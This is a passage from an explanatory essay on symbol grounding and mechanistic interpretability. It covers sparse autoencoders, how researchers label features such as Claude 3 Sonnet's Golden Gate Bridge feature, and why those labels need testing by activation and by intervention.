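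In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, his response to Floridi and colleagues, Harnad agrees that language models are not grounded, but his reason is that grounding requires a robot's capacity to interact with the things its words refer to. Wu's model has at most the perceptual part of what he requires, because it can't pick up a book or check whether a shape in a picture is a book or a box painted to look like one.

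Wu and colleagues say that Harnad requires symbols to be causally anchored to their referents, and they present their tests with the heads as evidence of such a link. The tests show that a representation of the scene causes the model to expect a word, but not which property of the scene the word depends on. A model with such heads could therefore still apply "metal" to anything that looks metallic.

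### How researchers find and name internal features

Researchers also label the states inside a model, which raises the problem of K1 again because someone has to look at a pattern and decide what to call it.

At each layer, the model represents a token by a vector with hundreds or thousands of numbers. A single number often responds to many unrelated things, such as legal language and pictures of dogs, so labelling the numbers one by one doesn't work well. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns to rewrite such a vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list:

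x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the model's vector, each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is a number, zero or greater, that measures how strongly its direction is present. Each direction, along with the rule for computing its strength, is a *feature*. The standard version is trained to reduce errors in the rewritten vector, with an added penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. This penalty keeps most strengths at zero.

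Suppose, for example, that the vector is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can use the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a total of 7, or it can use only the third at strength 5. Both options give exactly (3, 4), but the penalty makes training favour the single direction because its total is smaller. The preference for one feature over two comes from the penalty, since the vector itself doesn't determine which description is right. The engineer's choice of scales helped to determine the robot's clusters in a similar way.

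To label a feature, researchers collect the inputs that activate it most strongly. A person or another language model reads them and suggests what they have in common. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When they held the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

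### What the label "Golden Gate Bridge" could name

The label could refer to the bridge in San Francisco, the condition that activates the feature, or the feature's effect on the model's output. As with the hammer test, the inputs that activate a feature might be its meaning or only evidence of what it stands for.

Suppose a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" activates strongly on a photograph of the similar red suspension bridge in Lisbon. If the label describes what activates the feature, the activation is not an error, and the label should be something like "red suspension bridge". If the feature represents the bridge in San Francisco, it has activated on the wrong bridge. If the label describes the feature's effect on the output, the photograph alone doesn't show whether the label is right, and we need to see what the model outputs next.

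The same choice came up with the glazed bowl, where it led to the disjunction problem. Researchers can get more evidence from a model than from the hammer robot, because they can change a feature and observe the effect. But making the model talk about the bridge doesn't show that the feature represents the bridge. The feature might represent the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge", or a topic that includes fog, tourists and San Francisco.

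### Testing the labels

The inputs that activate a feature most strongly are a poor test of its label, because researchers used them to choose the label. Suppose the top 20 inputs all mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher then tests the feature on 10,000 new passages, 100 of which mention the bridge.

| Result on the new passages | Any activation | Strong activation only |
|---|---|---|
| Passages that activate the feature | 450 | 50 |
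| Of these, passages that mention the bridge | 90 | 48 |
| Share of activating passages that mention the bridge | 20% | 96% |
| Share of all bridge passages found | 90% | 48% |

In this invented case, "Golden Gate Bridge" describes what activates the feature strongly, but not what activates it in general. The other 360 passages might be about bridges in other cities, so someone who reads only the strongest examples would miss what the feature usually responds to.

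Testing the feature's effect might give a different result. Suppose that strengthening the feature makes the model mention the bridge in 95 out of 100 answers. Suppose also that with the feature set to zero, the model still names the bridge 90 times out of 100 when asked which bridge connects San Francisco to Marin County. The feature can then make the model talk about the bridge, but the model doesn't need the feature to name it.

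In 2025, researchers used a benchmark called AxBench to test how well labelled features from sparse autoencoders detect a concept in text and how well they steer a model towards it. Simpler methods that learn a direction from labelled examples were better at detection, and asking the model to include the concept was better at steering. These results are a reason to test a label before relying on it, but they don't show whether a failure came from a bad label or from the lack of any feature that fits the concept.

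Wu's experiment shows the value of testing causes. The gather and aggregate attention heads were both labeled by how information flowed through them, but the model's predictions got worse only when the aggregate heads were switched off.

An engineer can learn from a label that passes both kinds of test when a feature is active and what it does. Coelho Mollo and Millière think an account of what a model's states represent must also explain how those states can misrepresent and identify which states are representations. The last requirement is difficult to meet with sparse autoencoders, because researchers train them after the model has finished learning. Training could have given the model's own states a function because they helped it answer questions about the bridge. But when one feature or two can describe the same vector equally well, the model's training may have selected the single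 feature, the pair, or neither.
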